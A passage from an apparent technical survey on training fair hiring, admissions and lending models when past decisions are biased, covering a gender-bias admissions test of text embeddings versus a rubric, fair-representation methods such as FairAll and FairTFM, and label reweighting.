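On the two large datasets, pretraining on features alone made little difference. On German credit, VIME cut the gap from 31 points to 5 with almost no loss of accuracy, which is the most encouraging result for label-free pretraining on lending data. But that dataset has only 1,000 people, so a few different predictions can change the largest gap substantially. SCARF, which also pretrains without labels, reduced the gap much less and lost more than five points of accuracy. A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer if younger borrowers really do repay less often.

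Tayebi and colleagues also offer a proof that their pairing removes information about the group, but it contains a sign error. Let *Z* be the representation, *Y* the label, *S* the group and *π* the share of favourably labelled people whose partner comes from the other group. Using *I* for mutual information, their derivation finds that training increases

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) + (1 − *π*) × *I*(*Z*; *S* | *Y*).

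The second term measures how much information the representation contains about the group among people with the same label. Training therefore rewards group information unless every pair crosses between groups. The paper's theorem, however, subtracts this term, which would mean training penalises group information. The smaller gaps in the experiments do not depend on the theorem, but a firm should not rely on the theorem as a guarantee.

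The pairing could also do harm if the labels are biased. The managers at Brook rejected 75 applicants from group B, 25 of whom could do the job. FairContrast would pair each of those 25 with another rejected applicant from group B, usually one who could not do the job, and train the encoder to give the two similar representations.

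## A test on admissions: general text embeddings against a rubric

The closest direct test of label-free representations under biased labels comes from university admissions. Isley and colleagues froze a general text embedding that OpenAI had trained without any admissions decisions. They then trained a simple head on scores to which they had added a bias against women. They could therefore judge every model against the original scores.

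### The design

The data were 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy for 2025–2026. Each contained a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays. Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20, and most scores fell between 10 and 17. The researchers treated these scores as the intended label.

To make the recorded label, they drew a random number for each applicant, with an average of *b* and a standard deviation of 1, then added it to the score for men and subtracted it for women. On average, this shifts men's scores relative to women's by 2*b*. They varied *b* from 0 to 2.5, so the largest average shift was 5 points.

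OpenAI's encoder turned each type of document into a list of numbers. The researchers kept the first 250 numbers for each of the four types, about 1,000 per applicant, and added some structured data that did not include sex. On these inputs they trained a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights. They scored each applicant with a model trained on other applicants and counted the top 20% as admitted.

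The researchers measured bias with the correspondence experiment described earlier, comparing the model's scores for male and female versions of each application. Language models wrote these versions, changing pronouns, titles, family terms and memberships such as fraternities. They also replaced the applicant's name with one from the same country, but left interests such as ballet unchanged.

### What the head learned

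A model predicted applicants' sex from the embeddings with an AUC (area under the curve) of 99.6%. This means that for a randomly chosen man and woman, there was a 99.6% chance that the model rated the man as more likely to be male. Guessing would give 50%. Rewriting an application from female to male raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 91 percentage points on average.

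With these figures, the identity for numerical ratings given earlier, Proposition 2, predicts a bias of

−0.67 + 2*b* × 0.912,

which is about 1.2 points in men's favour when *b* is 1 and 3.9 points when *b* is 2.5. The measured bias matched this line almost exactly. The match was partly built in, because the injected bias met the formula's main assumption. Still, it means that the penalty on large weights gave women no noticeable protection, because sex was not a weak direction in these embeddings.

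The −0.67 is the baseline, which favoured women before the researchers added any bias. It may arise because the embeddings miss some qualifications that more women than men have. In this test, it would hide an unfair advantage for men of about 0.7 points.

As *b* rose, the share of women among those admitted fell steeply, to effectively zero at *b* = 2.5. The average original score of the admitted class also fell, because men with lower original scores displaced women with higher ones.

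The study did not include an encoder trained on the biased scores, so we cannot use it to judge whether the label-free encoder did better. At the largest setting, though, no encoder could have done much worse for women than the label-free one did.

### Redaction

One remedy is to remove signs of an applicant's sex before the encoder processes the text. Isley and colleagues, for example, replaced "he" and "she" with "they" and names with a placeholder. The male and female versions of an application then become identical and get the same score, so the correspondence experiment will always show no bias.

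A model could still predict sex from the redacted embeddings with an AUC of 81.2%. The remaining clues to sex are the same in both versions of an application, so the experiment doesn't measure their effect.

A rough calculation shows how much label bias could still affect the scores. Suppose half the applicants are men, and the evidence about sex follows a bell curve of the same width in each group. An AUC of 81.2% then means that the average estimated probability of being male is about 65% for men and 35% for women. The label bias would raise men's average score, relative to women's, by about 1.5 points, or 30% of the injected 5-point gap.

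Redaction leaves a similar amount of information in job applications. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) studied 709,000 résumés from eight US technology firms. They matched men and women with similar experience, education and skills, then deleted names, gendered words and hobbies. A language model still identified the applicant's sex with an AUC of 82%.

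They then deleted the words that this model relied on most. After 10,000 deletions the AUC was 72%, and after 40,000 it was 54%. They estimate that a firm could lower the AUC to about 70% without making its screening model less accurate. That may be optimistic, because they did not retrain the model that predicted sex after each round of deletions, and a retrained model might have predicted sex better from the remaining words. They also measured screening accuracy against recruiters' callbacks, so some of the accuracy lost below 70% could have been agreement with biased decisions.

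A résumé's phrasing can reveal gender even after the name is removed. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave language models identical job profiles under different names and asked for German résumés. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A simple classifier could still predict whether the name had been male or female, with an AUC of 90% for GPT-4o-mini's résumés and 91.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. The most consistent clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for "specialist", which the models used more for women. An applicant who asks a chatbot to write a CV may therefore add a clue to their gender that redaction misses. The résumés showed almost no trace of whether the name had been German or Turkish.

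Ethnicity is easier to infer when résumés differ in content. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 résumés for Singapore, varying details such as languages and hobbies but including no names. Language models could infer ethnicity from the listed languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer sex. The models' hiring judgements favoured details associated with Chinese and white men.

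### Averaging over male and female versions

The next remedy keeps the full text and scores both versions of every application. The final score is

*w* × (score of the male version) + (1 − *w*) × (score of the female version),

where *w* is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. With *w* at one half, an application that would get 15 as a man's and 13 as a woman's gets 14, whoever sent it. As with redaction, the correspondence experiment then finds no bias.

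Averaging generally did better than redaction, probably because names and pronouns are present during training, so the head fits most of the label bias through them, and averaging then cancels their effect. After redaction, the head can fit the bias only through subtler clues, which stay in the application when the model scores it.

But averaging also removed the original model's preference for women, which seems to have compensated for missing information about their qualifications. With equal weights, that change alone lowers women's scores by about a third of a point on average and raises men's by the same amount. Compared with the rubric described next, the method admitted substantially fewer women and a much less academically prepared class.

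### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric includes only what the decision-maker considers relevant, whereas redaction and averaging start with the whole application and are meant to cancel the signs of sex. Isley and colleagues worked with the programme's admissions staff to define 396 measures. Of these, 335 describe the academic record, such as the grade in microeconomics, 39 the letters, 14 the essays and 8 the work history. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on every measure, and the researchers reviewed cases where people and the models disagreed. The head then learned a weight for each measure from the biased scores.

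| Representation | Bias in the correspondence experiment | Admitted class |
|---|---|---|
| General embeddings | From −0.67 to about 3.9 points in men's favour as *b* rises | Share of women falls to about zero, and quality falls |
| Embeddings of redacted text | None, by construction | Label bias still affects who gets in |
| Embeddings, averaged over both versions | None, by construction | Generally better than redaction, but fewer women and weaker records than with the rubric |
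| Rubric | Almost none at any *b* | Highest share of women and highest quality at every *b* |

The researchers measured the rubric's result in the middle column by rerunning the whole scoring process on the male and female versions. The share of women stayed stable even under a large bias. The class was also the strongest by college grades and by scores on the GRE, a standardised test for graduate admissions. The researchers left out methods that make a representation independent of group, because these force equal selection rates.

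Neither the embeddings nor the rubric measures were fitted to the biased scores, so both representations are label-independent. The difference between their results must come from what they contain, most likely the information about sex.

### Why fewer features can predict better

Isley and colleagues also trained a model on the embeddings and the rubric together. It predicted the original scores less accurately than the rubric alone, although it had strictly more information. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give the exact condition for this. Let *X* be the smaller set of features and *Z* the extra ones. Measured by average squared error against the intended label,

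error using *X* and *Z* − error using *X* alone = *G* − 2*C*.

*G* is how much adding *Z* reduces the error against the recorded label, and it is never negative. *C* is the average covariance between the larger model's predictions and the intended label among people with the same *X*. It measures whether, within such a group, the people the larger model scores higher also tend to do better on the intended label.

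The extra features help only if *C* is more than half of *G*. If they contain nothing relevant beyond what *X* covers, *C* is zero and the error rises by *G*. In that case, extra features that predict the biased label better increase the error more.

Suppose half the applicants are women, the rubric contains no information about sex, and the embeddings add only that information. When *b* is 2.5, the larger model learns to add 2.5 points for men and subtract 2.5 for women. This lowers its squared error against the biased scores by 2.5², or 6.25, and raises its squared error against the original scores by the same amount.

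In the study, the two models that used embeddings predicted the biased scores better than the rubric did, but the rubric predicted the original scores best. An admissions office that tested the models against its own biased scores would have rejected the rubric.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found a similar effect in data to which nobody had added bias. Some US health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical spending, which understates the needs of Black patients because they have less access to care. One model predicted spending from 150 features. Another used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out demographics and past spending. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. The data were a synthetic copy of real records, made to protect privacy.

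The condition is hard to apply because *C* depends on the intended label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since police there catch a larger share of them, but is more likely to be arrested again. Including the neighbourhood then improves predictions of arrest and worsens predictions of crime, unless crime is sufficiently more common in such areas. When the researchers simulated offending for 25,918 people arrested for felonies, the model that included the neighbourhood predicted offending better under some assumptions about neighbourhoods and worse under others.

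### Weak points of the test

The officers' original scores may be biased. Isley and colleagues doubt it, because the model with both embeddings and rubric showed almost no bias before they added any. That is reasonable evidence, but an omitted qualification could have hidden a bias in the original scores, just as the −0.67 would hide a small injected bias. The comparison of college grades offers limited support, since grades are among the rubric's measures.

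Later performance would be a more independent check. In *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) predicted first-year grades using more than 13,000 applications to a public policy programme. These grades exist only for enrolled students, so they are selective labels. The researchers also found that better predictions often lead to the same decisions. Adding GRE scores to college grades substantially improved predictions, but when detailed application data were also available, using the scores would have raised admitted students' grades by only 0.03 grade points. Admission decisions are therefore better evidence for judging the rubric than prediction error.

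The injected bias was also unusually simple, because it depended only on sex. If assessors instead took two points off women who had had a career break, and the rubric recorded career breaks, the head would learn to penalise the break and the rubric would pass on the bias.

Isley and colleagues acknowledge that even the simple kind of bias can distort the weight of a legitimate criterion. Suppose public service is truly worth 1 point, and women make up 70% of applicants who have done it and 40% of those who have not. When *b* is 1, the biased labels lower the first group's average score by 0.4 and raise the second group's by 0.2. If no other measure reveals sex, the head gives public service a weight of only 0.4 points. When *b* is 2.5, the weight is −0.5, so the model penalises public service. The correspondence experiment would find no bias in either case, because changing a name and pronouns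 does not change an applicant's public service.

The stable share of women suggests this effect was small in the study. But the researchers do not report how well the 396 measures together predict sex, which would help show how much the result depends on this pool of applicants.

Caution is needed mainly because the rubric and the scores came from the same institution. The researchers built the rubric by reading the officers' guidelines and watching them work, then judged it by how well it recovered those officers' scores. The rubric therefore likely contained nearly everything that determined the "true" label, and in that case extra features only do harm. If a university had mistaken ideas about merit, its rubric would include them and would score better on this test as a result.

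Blair-Loy, Reynders and Cech, in *Productivity metrics and hiring rubrics are warped by cultural schemas of merit*, argue that shared ideas of merit in academic science distort both the design of rubrics and the scores people give. *Can rubrics combat gender bias in faculty hiring?* (2022) describes a university department that hired one woman among nine people before it used rubrics and three among nine afterwards. These numbers are very small, the paper does not attribute the whole change to rubrics, and some bias persisted in the scoring.

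A language model that fills in the rubric could add its own bias. Anzenberg and colleagues found significant demographic bias when language models judged job candidates. Given the results of the correspondence experiment, names and pronouns probably had no large direct effect here, but the experiment did not vary subtler demographic clues such as hobbies. Most of the rubric's measures are facts about courses and grades, though the 53 measures of essays and letters leave more room for judgement.

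### What carries over to hiring and lending

Like this university, employers have long documents, past human judgements and no direct record of who would have done well. If Brook runs its CVs through a general text embedding and trains a head on its managers' decisions, it should expect the head's predictions to depend on the applicant's sex. Removing names would not reliably prevent this.

A rubric is harder to transfer because 374 of the 396 measures came from transcripts and letters, which a warehouse supervisor's CV doesn't include. Brook could record safety certificates, years of supervising and experience with its stock system, but a short list is more likely to omit something that matters, and the remaining measures may act as proxies for it. Brook would also have to define each measure carefully to avoid penalising maternity leave, as in the example from Adriaensen and colleagues.

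Brook would also struggle to check the result. Performance reviews are the natural substitute for the original admissions scores, but *The Fragility of Fairness* notes that reviews are often less accurate for some groups and skewed against them.

The admissions result applies much less to a lender that trains on repayment. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra features generally improve predictions of the intended label when label errors are unrelated to the applicants' features, so in that case a short rubric would reduce accuracy with no benefit. A rubric also wouldn't solve the lender's larger problem, selective labels. The admissions result is relevant if the lender instead trains on its loan officers' approvals, or if its repayment records depend on which borrowers the staff treated leniently.

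## Removing the group from the representation as well

A head can reproduce the managers' bias on new applicants only if the representation contains information that helps distinguish the groups. The admissions rubric left out most of that information by recording only what staff considered relevant. Other methods start with all the data and train an encoder to remove information about the group.

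### Three ways to hide the group

*10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and colleagues, whose method assigned each person to one of a set of prototypes. For each prototype, a random member of one group had to have the same chance of being assigned to it as a random member of the other, according to *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021).

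Most later methods minimise a weighted sum, which Cerrato and colleagues write as

(1 − *γ*) × classification loss + *γ* × fairness loss.

The classification loss is high when the representation predicts the label badly, and the fairness loss is high when the representation reveals the group. The weight *γ*, between 0 and 1, balances the two losses. An encoder trained this way learns from the recorded labels, so its representation depends on them even if it is independent of the group.

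Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, do without the labels. They had in mind a company that sells data without knowing what its customers will predict. Their encoder minimises

*L* + *λD*²,

where *L* is the loss on a task built from the data alone, such as reconstruction, and *D* is a distance between the groups called the maximum mean discrepancy. To compute it, take pairs of people and score how similar their representations are, from near 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones. Then

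*D*² = average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity across the groups.

If the average is 0.6 within each group and 0.2 across them, *D*² is 0.8. If the encoder mixes the groups completely, all three averages are equal and *D*² is zero. Training raises *λ* while the distance is above a chosen tolerance and lowers it otherwise. If the penalty works, the representation depends on neither the labels nor the group.

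Another approach adds an adversary, a second head trained to predict the group from the representation. Training updates the adversary normally but reverses the sign of its gradient before passing it to the encoder, which changes the encoder so that the group is harder to predict.

The third approach gives an autoencoder the sensitive attribute as a separate input. It usually relies on a variational autoencoder, which describes each person by a bell curve and draws the code at random from that curve. Training maximises

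E[log *p*(*x* | *z*, *s*)] − KL(*q*(*z* | *x*, *s*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The expression E[log *p*(*x* | *z*, *s*)] measures how well the decoder rebuilds the person's data *x* from the code *z* and the group *s*. The KL term measures how far the person's bell curve, *q*, is from a standard one, *p*(*z*), which is the same for everybody. Putting information into the code increases this penalty. Because the decoder already has the group, repeating it in the code increases the penalty without helping the decoder rebuild *x*.

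In the earlier example with 400 weak proxies, an encoder limited to one number would have used it to predict the group. That prediction is useless when the decoder is already given the group. This design discourages the encoder from storing group information but doesn't prevent it, so the variational fair autoencoder, which Louizos and colleagues published in 2016, adds a penalty on the distance between the groups' representations.

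### The assumptions behind FairAll

Rateike and colleagues built FairAll, a decision-making system, around a variational autoencoder of this kind. FairAll is the most relevant of these methods because it begins with unlabelled data and targets both label bias and selective labels.

In their university example, the intended label *Y* is potential and the recorded label *Ỹ* is university grades. They assume that potential is independent of the group *S*, and that potential, group and random noise *E* together produce both the features *X* and the recorded label. Discrimination can therefore distort school grades as well as university grades. Favier and colleagues' model is more optimistic because it assumes that bias does not affect the features.

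Two lemmas connect these assumptions to the autoencoder. They use entropy, written *H*, which measures how uncertain a quantity is. The first lemma requires the features and recorded label to be a one-to-one function of potential, group and noise. In that case

*H*(*X*, *Ỹ* | *S*) = *H*(*Y*) + *H*(*E*).

Once you know a student's group, all that remains to learn from the file is the student's potential and some noise. The second lemma concerns the code *Z* of an autoencoder that receives the group separately. The information that the code shares with the file, given the group, is

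*I*(*Z*; *X*, *Ỹ* | *S*) = *H*(*X*, *Ỹ* | *S*) − Δ,

where Δ is the information lost because reconstruction is imperfect. Combining the two gives *H*(*Y*) + *H*(*E*) − Δ, so a good code contains the student's potential, mixed with noise.

The one-to-one requirement means that a complete file would determine each student's potential exactly, which no real file does. The proof also requires potential, group and noise to be jointly independent, although the lemma assumes only that each pair is independent. The lemmas measure how much information the code contains but don't show that it contains none about the group, which depends on how training turns out.

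### How FairAll learns

In Phase I, FairAll trains the autoencoder on features and group membership alone. A university could use the records of everyone who finished school in a given year, including those who never applied.

Phase II begins with an existing admissions policy and runs for 200 rounds of 64 applicants. In each round, the current policy uses each applicant's code to set a chance of acceptance, then decides at random according to that chance. The chance is never zero, so the university keeps learning about kinds of applicants it would otherwise always refuse. It then sees the recorded labels of those it accepted and uses them to update the autoencoder and the policy.

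Refused applicants have no label, but FairAll can still learn from them because it models the decision-maker's gain instead of the label. If accepting someone costs 0.5 and a favourable outcome is worth 1, the gain is 0.5 for a good acceptance, −0.5 for a bad one and 0 for a refusal. Because every applicant has a known gain, the autoencoder can train on the whole pool without the unstable weights described earlier. A separate classifier that estimates the missing outcomes still needs those weights.

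FairAll's representation is independent of the recorded labels only at the start. In Phase II, FairAll uses those labels to update the encoder, which is a form of fine-tuning.

### Results on simulated students

Rateike and colleagues first tested FairAll on simulated law students, for whom they knew the right answer. Each student has a level of knowledge *K*, which depends on potential, and a group *S* of +1 or −1. Apart from small random errors,

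- the admission test score is 4*K* + 3.5*S*,
- the grade average is 0.75*K* + *S*,
- the student passes the first year if 1.3*K* + *S* is above zero.

A student in the favoured group passes with knowledge above −0.77, while a student in the other group needs knowledge above 0.77. The bias therefore affects only students between those levels, which is more realistic than flipping labels at random.

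After 200 rounds, FairAll came close to the best fair policy in both gains and fairness. The researchers measured demographic parity and counterfactual fairness, which requires that a student would have received the same decision had they belonged to the other group. A competing method that penalised unequal acceptance rates reached similar gains, but its acceptance gap was larger and less stable, and its counterfactual unfairness grew over time.

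FairAll gained less than an unconstrained model when the researchers measured gains by the recorded label. When they measured by true potential, the two gained about the same, and FairAll discriminated much less. Wick and colleagues' simulations had the same pattern.

However, the simulation suits the method unusually well. Subtracting 3.5 times the grade average from the test score leaves 1.375*K*, so this step alone removes the group and recovers the student's knowledge. Together, the two features reveal knowledge and group almost perfectly, much as the first lemma requires, but Brook's CVs would not reveal both so completely.

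### What Phase I contributed

The researchers also ran FairAll without Phase I. This version still gave the autoencoder the group as a separate input and still learned from refused applicants. Its gains approached the optimum, but its decisions did not settle at the fair optimum, and their fairness varied widely between rounds and between runs. Another version kept Phase I but used only accepted applicants in Phase II. It came very close to the fair optimum, but its gains were still below the optimum after 200 rounds.

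Supplying the group separately was therefore not enough to make the decisions fair, and the improvement came from adding Phase I. The encoder may have benefited from starting without the biased labels, but Phase I also supplied 5,000 extra people, and the autoencoder went through their records 2,000 times, compared with one pass per round in Phase II. Any of these changes could explain the improvement. Separating them would require training two encoders on the same extra people for the same length of time, one with the recorded labels and one without, which the researchers did not do.

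The advantage of Phase I is also hard to find in real data. The researchers used German credit records, COMPAS and a US survey of medical care. The table gives averages over the whole learning process, starting from a strict policy. Each gap is the percentage-point difference in acceptance rates between men and women in the credit data, and between racial groups in the other two datasets.

| Method | Gain per 100 credit applicants | Gap, credit | Gap, COMPAS | Gap, medical care |
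|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairAll, both phases | 20.3 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| FairAll without Phase I | 19.8 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 9.4 |
| Phase I, then accepted applicants only | 16.3 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 10.3 |
| Network with a penalty on the gap | 19.4 | 10.2 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Network without the penalty | 20.4 | 10.8 | 14.6 | 19.1 |

Skipping Phase I left slightly smaller gaps on the credit and medical data, though by less than one standard deviation. When the researchers started from a more lenient policy, the gap on the credit data was instead smaller with Phase I (8.7 points) than without it (10.8 points). These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that Phase I made lending fairer. The credit data contain only 1,000 people, so the same people must have applied many times to fill 200 rounds of 64 applications, or 12,800 in total.

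FairAll as a whole had higher gains and somewhat smaller gaps than the network with a penalty on all three datasets. This supports learning from refused applicants, but it cannot show that the decisions matched the intended label, which is unknown in these datasets.

### When the groups really differ

The assumption of equal intended labels is harder to defend for lenders than for universities. For the credit data, Rateike and colleagues take the intended label to be willingness to repay, but they acknowledge that a bank's income depends on ability to repay, which may differ by sex because of the pay gap.

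Group-independence leads to equal selection rates whether or not the groups are equally qualified. If the representation contains nothing about the group, any decision based on it alone is independent of the group, so each group's share of the people selected equals its share of the applicants. Isley and colleagues object that this can penalise the better-qualified group. Suppose a university has 100 places, and 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men who apply are qualified. Selecting 50 of each turns away at least ten qualified women and admits at least ten unqualified men. Isley and colleagues add that removing the group might also count as illegal balancing by sex or race, though they note that legal scholars disagree.

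The loss in accuracy has a simple lower bound. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of groups A and B with a favourable label, and let *q* be the share selected from each. At least |*a* − *q*| of group A and |*b* − *q*| of group B must get the wrong decision, so the two error rates add up to at least |*a* − *b*|, however good the encoder is. Shen and colleagues cite Zhao and Gordon among the researchers who have shown such trade-offs between fairness and accuracy, and prove a related result themselves. When the groups' rates differ, hiding the group more thoroughly limits how well a representation can predict the label. This conflict disappears when the rates are equal.

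Label bias can inflate this bound. Brook's managers hired 50% of group A and 25% of group B, so when Brook tests any group-independent model against their decisions, the error rates for the two groups will add up to at least 25 points. Half of each group can do the job, so the bound measured against ability is zero, and all 25 points come from the managers' bias. If only 40% of group B could do the job, the bound measured against ability would be 10 points, and the other 15 would come from bias. Brook cannot tell from its records alone which case applies.

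Equal rates can also be defended when qualifications do differ. Rateike and colleagues cite Hertweck and colleagues, who hold that demographic parity can be justified in some cases where unjust circumstances have given groups different abilities. Rateike and colleagues also cite a warning from Wachter and colleagues that a loan somebody cannot repay may deepen inequality, so the argument is weaker for lending than for a training scheme.

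As an earlier example showed, a representation can hide the group among applicants in general but not among the qualified ones. The harm can be severe even if the groups are equally qualified. Suppose each of Brook's applicants has a code of 0 or 1, and each code is equally common in both groups. The applicants who can do the job are those with code 1 in group A and those with code 0 in group B. Nobody can infer an applicant's group from the code alone, but shortlisting everyone with code 1 selects all of group A's able applicants and none of group B's.

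Biased labels would push the head towards that rule. If managers reject 30% of group B's able applicants, code 1 scores 0.5 and code 0 scores only 0.35. Shen and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the representation also predicts the target label perfectly, and shrinks proportionally as the prediction improves. But the target label has to be ability, and if Brook has recorded only hiring decisions, it cannot measure how well a representation predicts ability.

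### When the applicants change

A firm might want to train one encoder and use it for every branch and vacancy, but Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every possible population of applicants.

Unless a classifier gives everyone the same answer, it must accept some people in one group and refuse some in the other. In a population made up of only those people, the acceptance rate is 100% for the first group and 0% for the second. The paper's introduction makes the broader claim that parity must fail for at least one of any two tasks with different populations, but the proof establishes only that parity fails for some population.

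The researchers illustrate the problem with a bank branch that has 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, a different ratio from the data used to design the representation. The example is unconvincing because parity compares rates within each group, and changing only the groups' sizes doesn't change those rates. The rates can change when the mix of people within a group changes. Suppose short job histories are equally common in both groups across Alder's national data, so an encoder that hides the group can keep them. At a branch beside a university, group B's applicants may be mostly students and group A's mostly staff. A short job history then reveals the group, and a model that penalises it approves a smaller share of group B.

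Lechner and colleagues also consider two prediction tasks with the same applicants, such as repaying a mortgage and repaying a credit card. They prove that if the groups differ in the true outcome on either task, no single representation can allow perfect predictions on both tasks while ensuring that every classifier built on it has equal error rates across groups.

These results rule out a guarantee that holds in all circumstances, which a supplier of ready-made encoders would need to offer. They do not show that an encoder will fail at a particular branch. Shen and colleagues say their bounds show what is possible when the population stays the same. A firm that knows some applicants' groups could therefore recheck the representation whenever its applicants change.

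### Group information that survives

The encoder may not have removed information about the group, even on the original population. Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets, including German credit records. They varied the fairness weight *γ* from 0 to 1, then ran an automated search for the classifier that best predicted the group from each representation. In all, they trained about 225,000 models and ran 110,000 searches.

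The results depended on the type of encoder. Four methods, including the variational fair autoencoder, drew the code at random or rounded it to a few levels. With a high enough *γ*, the software could do little better than guess the group from these codes. The other four, including Zemel and colleagues' original method and one that used an adversary, computed an exact, unrounded code. The software often predicted the group from this code much better than chance, even at high *γ*.

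Cerrato and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If each layer of a network turns different inputs into different outputs, no information is lost, so the last layer contains as much about the group as the raw data did. Randomness and rounding avoid the problem because they can give different people the same code. The theorem overstates the difficulty somewhat, since an ordinary layer can also merge different people, for example by giving a feature zero weight. It also includes information that a simple head may be unable to use. The experiments are stronger evidence because they measured what a classifier could recover.

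On COMPAS, the adversarial method's decisions looked fair even though its representation still revealed the group. The researchers suggest that a weak final classifier can produce this result, because when label and group are correlated, a model that predicts the label badly also tends to have a smaller gap between groups. If Brook later trained a better classifier on the same representation, using its managers' decisions as labels, the bias could return.

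FairAll's autoencoder draws its codes at random, so it belongs to the more promising type. Anyone who uses it should still test the codes with several strong classifiers, since another model may be able to recover the group even when a single adversary can't or the measured distance between groups is near zero.

### Foundation models for tables

Recent tabular foundation models let a bank make predictions without training a model of its own. The bank supplies a table of past applicants with their outcomes, and the model uses these as examples when it scores new applicants. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, added an adversary to such a model and called the result FairTFM.

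They trained it on artificial tables. For each table, they picked a column at random to play the part of the sensitive attribute, and trained one head to predict the outcome and another to predict that column. The training loss is

prediction loss for the outcome + *λ* × prediction loss for the sensitive attribute,

with the sign of the second head's corrections reversed before they reach the encoder. Because the chosen column keeps changing, the model learns to hide whichever attribute a user marks as sensitive. The bank has to mark it for the past applicants but need not supply it for new ones.

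On 120 prediction tasks built from US census survey data, FairTFM reduced gaps between groups by 32–75% compared with the strongest ordinary model of this type, but its accuracy was 2–11% lower. When the researchers tried to recover the sensitive attribute from income data for Alabama, they reached an AUC of 0.78 from the raw features, 0.75 from a similar model without the adversary, and only 0.54 from FairTFM at its strongest setting. At a milder setting, the AUC for predicting the outcome fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. Older methods that a firm trains for one task with a fairness constraint did better on some measures, particularly for age.

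FairTFM's weights are not trained on a bank's past decisions, but its predictions depend on those decisions, because the model processes the recorded labels in its examples together with the new applicant's features. Each applicant's representation therefore depends on the labels, even without fine-tuning. If Alder supplied its officers' decisions as examples, the model would predict what the officers would decide, and only the adversary's earlier training would limit the effect of their bias. Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM on outcomes such as income and employment, and measured accuracy against the same recorded labels. Their results are evidence that the model can hide group membership, but not that it corrects biased decisions.

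### Getting the sensitive attribute

All of these methods require data on which group some people belong to, and many lenders do not have it. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, by Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, reports that as of 2020, US creditors could not ask for or collect an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions mainly for testing compliance with fair-lending law. Mortgages, which are covered by the reporting law described earlier, are the main exception in practice. In Europe, data-protection law sets stricter conditions for collecting and using such data.

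The methods differ in how much group data they need, and when.

| Method | Does the encoder use recorded labels? | Whose group must the firm know? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty without labels | No | People in the training data |
| FairAll | Not in Phase I, but in Phase II | Everyone in the training data and every new applicant |
| FairTFM | Yes, as examples when it makes predictions | The past applicants used as examples |

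FairAll is the hardest for a lender to use, because its encoder takes the applicant's group as an input. The final decision depends only on the code, but the lender would still be using sex or race to compute that code. Lahoti and colleagues note that US regulators prohibit creditors from using demographic information to make decisions.

Their own method does not need group data. It trains a second model to find regions of the data where the first makes large errors, then gives the people in those regions more weight. On three standard datasets, this improved ranking accuracy for the group with the worst results. But the method finds errors by comparing predictions with the recorded labels, and it did worse when those labels were noisy. If a bank's officers were biased, it could therefore give extra weight to their wrongful refusals, as Chai and Wang's method could.

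Cerrato and colleagues describe a different arrangement, in which a trusted regulator holds the sensitive attribute, trains the encoder and gives the lender only the codes. The lender could then train any head it liked without handling the group data, but a head trained on biased approvals would use whatever group information the regulator had failed to remove.

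## Correcting the labels instead of the representation

Changing the encoder leaves the managers' wrong decisions in the labels, and the prediction head still learns from them. The alternative is to correct the labels or change how training uses them. If this worked perfectly, a representation could reveal a person's group without passing on the managers' bias.

The records don't show which labels are wrong, so each method has to assume something about how the intended labels turned into the recorded ones. To compare most of these assumptions, suppose Brook has 200 past applicants from each group, and half of each group looked promising on paper. The managers labelled group A correctly but rejected 40% of group B's able applicants.

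| | Promising, group A | Others, group A | Promising, group B | Others, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Hired | 80 | 20 | 48 | 12 |

An ordinary classifier rejects everyone in group B, as in the earlier example with this flip rate. It scores the promising applicants in group B at 48%, compared with 80% for those in group A.

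### Reweighting the records

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) assumes that biased decision-makers otherwise try to be accurate, so that the recorded labels are the closest to the intended ones, in KL divergence, of all labellings with a given amount of bias. It also assumes that the intended labels satisfy a fairness condition, such as equal rates of favourable labels across groups.

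The bias therefore divides a disadvantaged group's odds of a favourable label by a constant, e^λ. To undo this, training gives that group's favourable labels a weight of e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and its unfavourable labels a weight of 1/(1 + e^λ). Everyone else's labels get a weight of one half. Suppose e^λ is 3 and the managers hired 50 of 100 group B applicants with identical features. The 50 favourable labels weigh 0.75 each, or 37.5 in total, and the 50 unfavourable ones weigh 0.25 each, or 12.5 in total, so the model learns a score of 75% for these applicants. The labels don't change, which Jiang and Nachum consider a legal advantage because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

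Since λ is unknown, the algorithm finds it by repeated training:

1. Set λ to zero and train a classifier.
2. Subtract the overall rate of favourable predictions from the disadvantaged group's rate.
3. Lower λ by that difference times a fixed step size, so that a shortfall raises λ.
4. Recompute the weights, retrain and repeat.

If group B's rate is 20%, the overall rate is 30% and the step size is 1, λ rises from 0 to 0.1. Group B's weights become 0.525 for favourable labels and 0.475 for unfavourable ones.

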